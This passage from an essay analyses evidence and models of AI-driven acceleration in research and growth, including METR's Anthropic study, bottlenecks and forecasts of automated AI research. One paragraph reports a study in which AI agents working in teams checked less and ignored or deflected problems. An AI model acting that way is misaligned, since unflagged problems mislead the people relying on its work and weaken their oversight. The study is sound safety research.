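In Jones and Tonetti's business scenario, machines initially take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Since people now do about a fifth of tasks, that is about a third of one per cent of all tasks. Automation is much faster in GATE because investors spend as much as is worthwhile. Its default run implies that they should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The Stargate project, one of the largest actual commitments, was for $500 billion.

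Potlogea and Ho consider the 23% growth that GATE's default run forecasts for 2027 far too aggressive, and they can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less than they should according to the model. GATE also leaves out the time firms need to adopt new technology and the robots that manual work would require. However, it understates growth by assuming that technology outside AI never improves. The model is most useful for showing that a large acceleration doesn't require AI to do everything, but it is a poor guide to when one would happen.

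### Experiments, trials and computing power

The slow steps in research are often physical. Suppose a drug trial takes five years and one candidate in ten works. AI that designs candidates faster won't produce more drugs if hospitals are already running all the trials they can. But if it also screens out enough likely failures that two in ten of the tested candidates work, the same number of trials yields twice as many drugs. Each trial still takes five years, so research that needs one trial's results to design the next hardly speeds up.

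AI can sometimes remove the slow step. Researchers used to work out protein structures in the laboratory, until the AI system AlphaFold2 learned to predict them. Hill and Stein found that research on proteins with no previously known structure then increased relative to research on proteins whose structure was known. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) discuss this result in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, alongside less favourable evidence from drug companies, where AI helped most with moderately novel drugs and at firms whose experts could rule out false leads.

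AI research needs few physical trials, but it needs computing power for experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) discusses METR's study of Anthropic and argues that the strictest views about such bottlenecks must be wrong if AI has already roughly doubled the company's pace of progress. In the ten-step arithmetic, progress could at most double if AI couldn't speed up half of the work at all, so a doubling would mean that the fixed part is about half or less. That part could be a third of the work, which would cap the gain at three times, or a hundredth, which would cap it at a hundred.

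Davidson therefore still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck a little later. Some better algorithms may also work better only in larger models, so progress would slow if companies couldn't keep building larger models. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this conclusion but notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis supporting it, so outsiders can't check it.

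### Do many copies count as many researchers?

Suppose a problem has 100 equally promising approaches. If 100 researchers each pick one at random, together they try about 63, and 200 researchers try about 87. Doubling the number of researchers raises the number of approaches tried by 37%, which makes λ about 0.45. If all the researchers are copies of one model and agree on the best approach, they try only one, however many there are, and λ is zero. But copies that share a list of what the others are doing can each take a different approach. Doubling their number from 50 to 100 then doubles the number of approaches tried, so λ is one. λ could exceed one if every copy immediately learned from what the others found.

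Nobody has measured λ for AI researchers directly. In 2026, the company Axiom Math used dozens of AI agents to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company's account, says this took 24 days. Copies should work together well on this task, because a proof divides into parts and a computer can check each one. Estimating λ from this project would require a second run with half as many agents.

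Teams do less well when nobody is clearly responsible for checking. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents working in teams on software and consulting tasks checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. The study was about safety, but research also suffers if an error spreads to every copy that builds on it. The result also suggests that λ depends on how people organise the agents as well as on how alike the agents are.

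AI seems to raise human scientists' output while narrowing the range of topics they study. Hao and colleagues, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%. Scientists who take up AI may already have been more productive, so AI probably doesn't explain all of the threefold difference.

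Bazzichi and colleagues present a model in which research can become narrower even if AI systems differ. Firms make discoveries by combining ideas, and choose how far apart those ideas are. A distant combination is less likely to work, but it brings a larger advance and opens up more opportunities for later research. AI makes distant combinations relatively easier, so firms at first choose more distant ones. But AI also helps their rivals, and the new opportunities attract more rivals, so a firm that makes a discovery has less time to profit before a rival overtakes it. Past some point, this leads firms to choose safer combinations.

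In the main simulation, firms turn cautious once AI does about 80% of research tasks, but knowledge still grows faster because discoveries become more frequent. In a second simulation, where new opportunities draw in many more rivals, firms turn cautious at about 25%, and the growth of knowledge peaks at about 70% and then falls. The two cases are equivalent to a λ of 0.5 and 0.7, with β at zero in both. Bazzichi and colleagues chose these values for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts. Firms in the model become less ambitious as automation increases only if radical discoveries attract more competition than modest ones.

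### What the measurements count

The largest reported gains are in the amount of code produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up research much less, because coding is only part of the work. If coding had taken 57% of the time, research as a whole would go twice as fast.

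METR's study measures progress in points on an index of model capability. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

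A 1.7-fold rise in the pace of progress would take 1.7 times as much research effort if λ is one, and almost three times as much if λ is 0.5. But this assumes that every point on the index represents the same percentage improvement in technology, which nobody has shown. Most of the tests behind the index also have clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

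Google DeepMind found no such acceleration in its own work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements can be true if AI research is getting harder, because a laboratory may then need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

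METR also measures AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours. These were mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and models did worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

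In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although the best averaged 82% of that standard. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. If these weaknesses last, choosing and judging research will limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. They may not last, since METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

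### Why proofs and papers are not productivity

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof shows that AI can make discoveries that the best researchers had failed to make for more than a century. But mathematics has few of the bottlenecks that slow other fields, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Faster progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how fast medicine or construction will advance.

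A proof also raises productivity only if somebody uses it to make something better or more cheaply. The immediate effect of proving the Riemann hypothesis is likely to be small, because mathematicians long ago worked out what would follow if it were true.

The number of papers is an even weaker guide. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the server's managers say moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". If AI makes papers easier to write, their number can double while the number of useful ideas hardly changes. As with patents, an estimate of λ or φ based on paper counts would then be badly wrong for productivity.

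Total factor productivity shows no acceleration so far. In the US it grew 0.8% in 2025, slightly below its average since 1987. Most of the speed-up METR measured came later, and new technology can take years to spread. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with any forecast that AI would have transformed growth by 2025.

### What each forecast assumes

Forecasts of economic growth differ less in λ and β than in how fast they let machines improve and take over tasks.

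| Forecast | Growth | λ and β | Assumptions about bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, business scenario | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 1 and 3 | σ = 0.3; machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer scenario | Almost 10% a year by 2040 | 1 and 3 | σ = 0.3; machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people |
| GATE, default | Over 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks | None for technology outside AI | σ ≈ 0.6; no delay for robots or adoption |
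| GATE, cautious version | 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks | None for technology outside AI | σ ≈ 0.6; less investment, and workers can't change tasks |

Roodman's extrapolation, in which world output reaches infinity in 2047, doesn't belong in this comparison because it uses neither exponent and makes no assumption about bottlenecks.

Predicted dates for advanced AI have moved much earlier during 2026. In February, a simple model by METR's Thomas Kwa put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Its forecasters now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence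 is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast depends on how reliable such measurements are.

What happens after automated researchers arrive depends on λ and β for AI software. Their arrival date doesn't depend on β for the economy as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. With a fixed stock of computers, the acceleration can compound only if λ stays above β and no slow step holds up the research.

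A single speed-up can't show that this condition holds, because the initial jump depends on λ, not β. Davidson therefore takes the METR study as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. Anthropic's computing power was also growing while METR measured its progress, so the study doesn't show how fast AI research would go if only the number of AI researchers increased.
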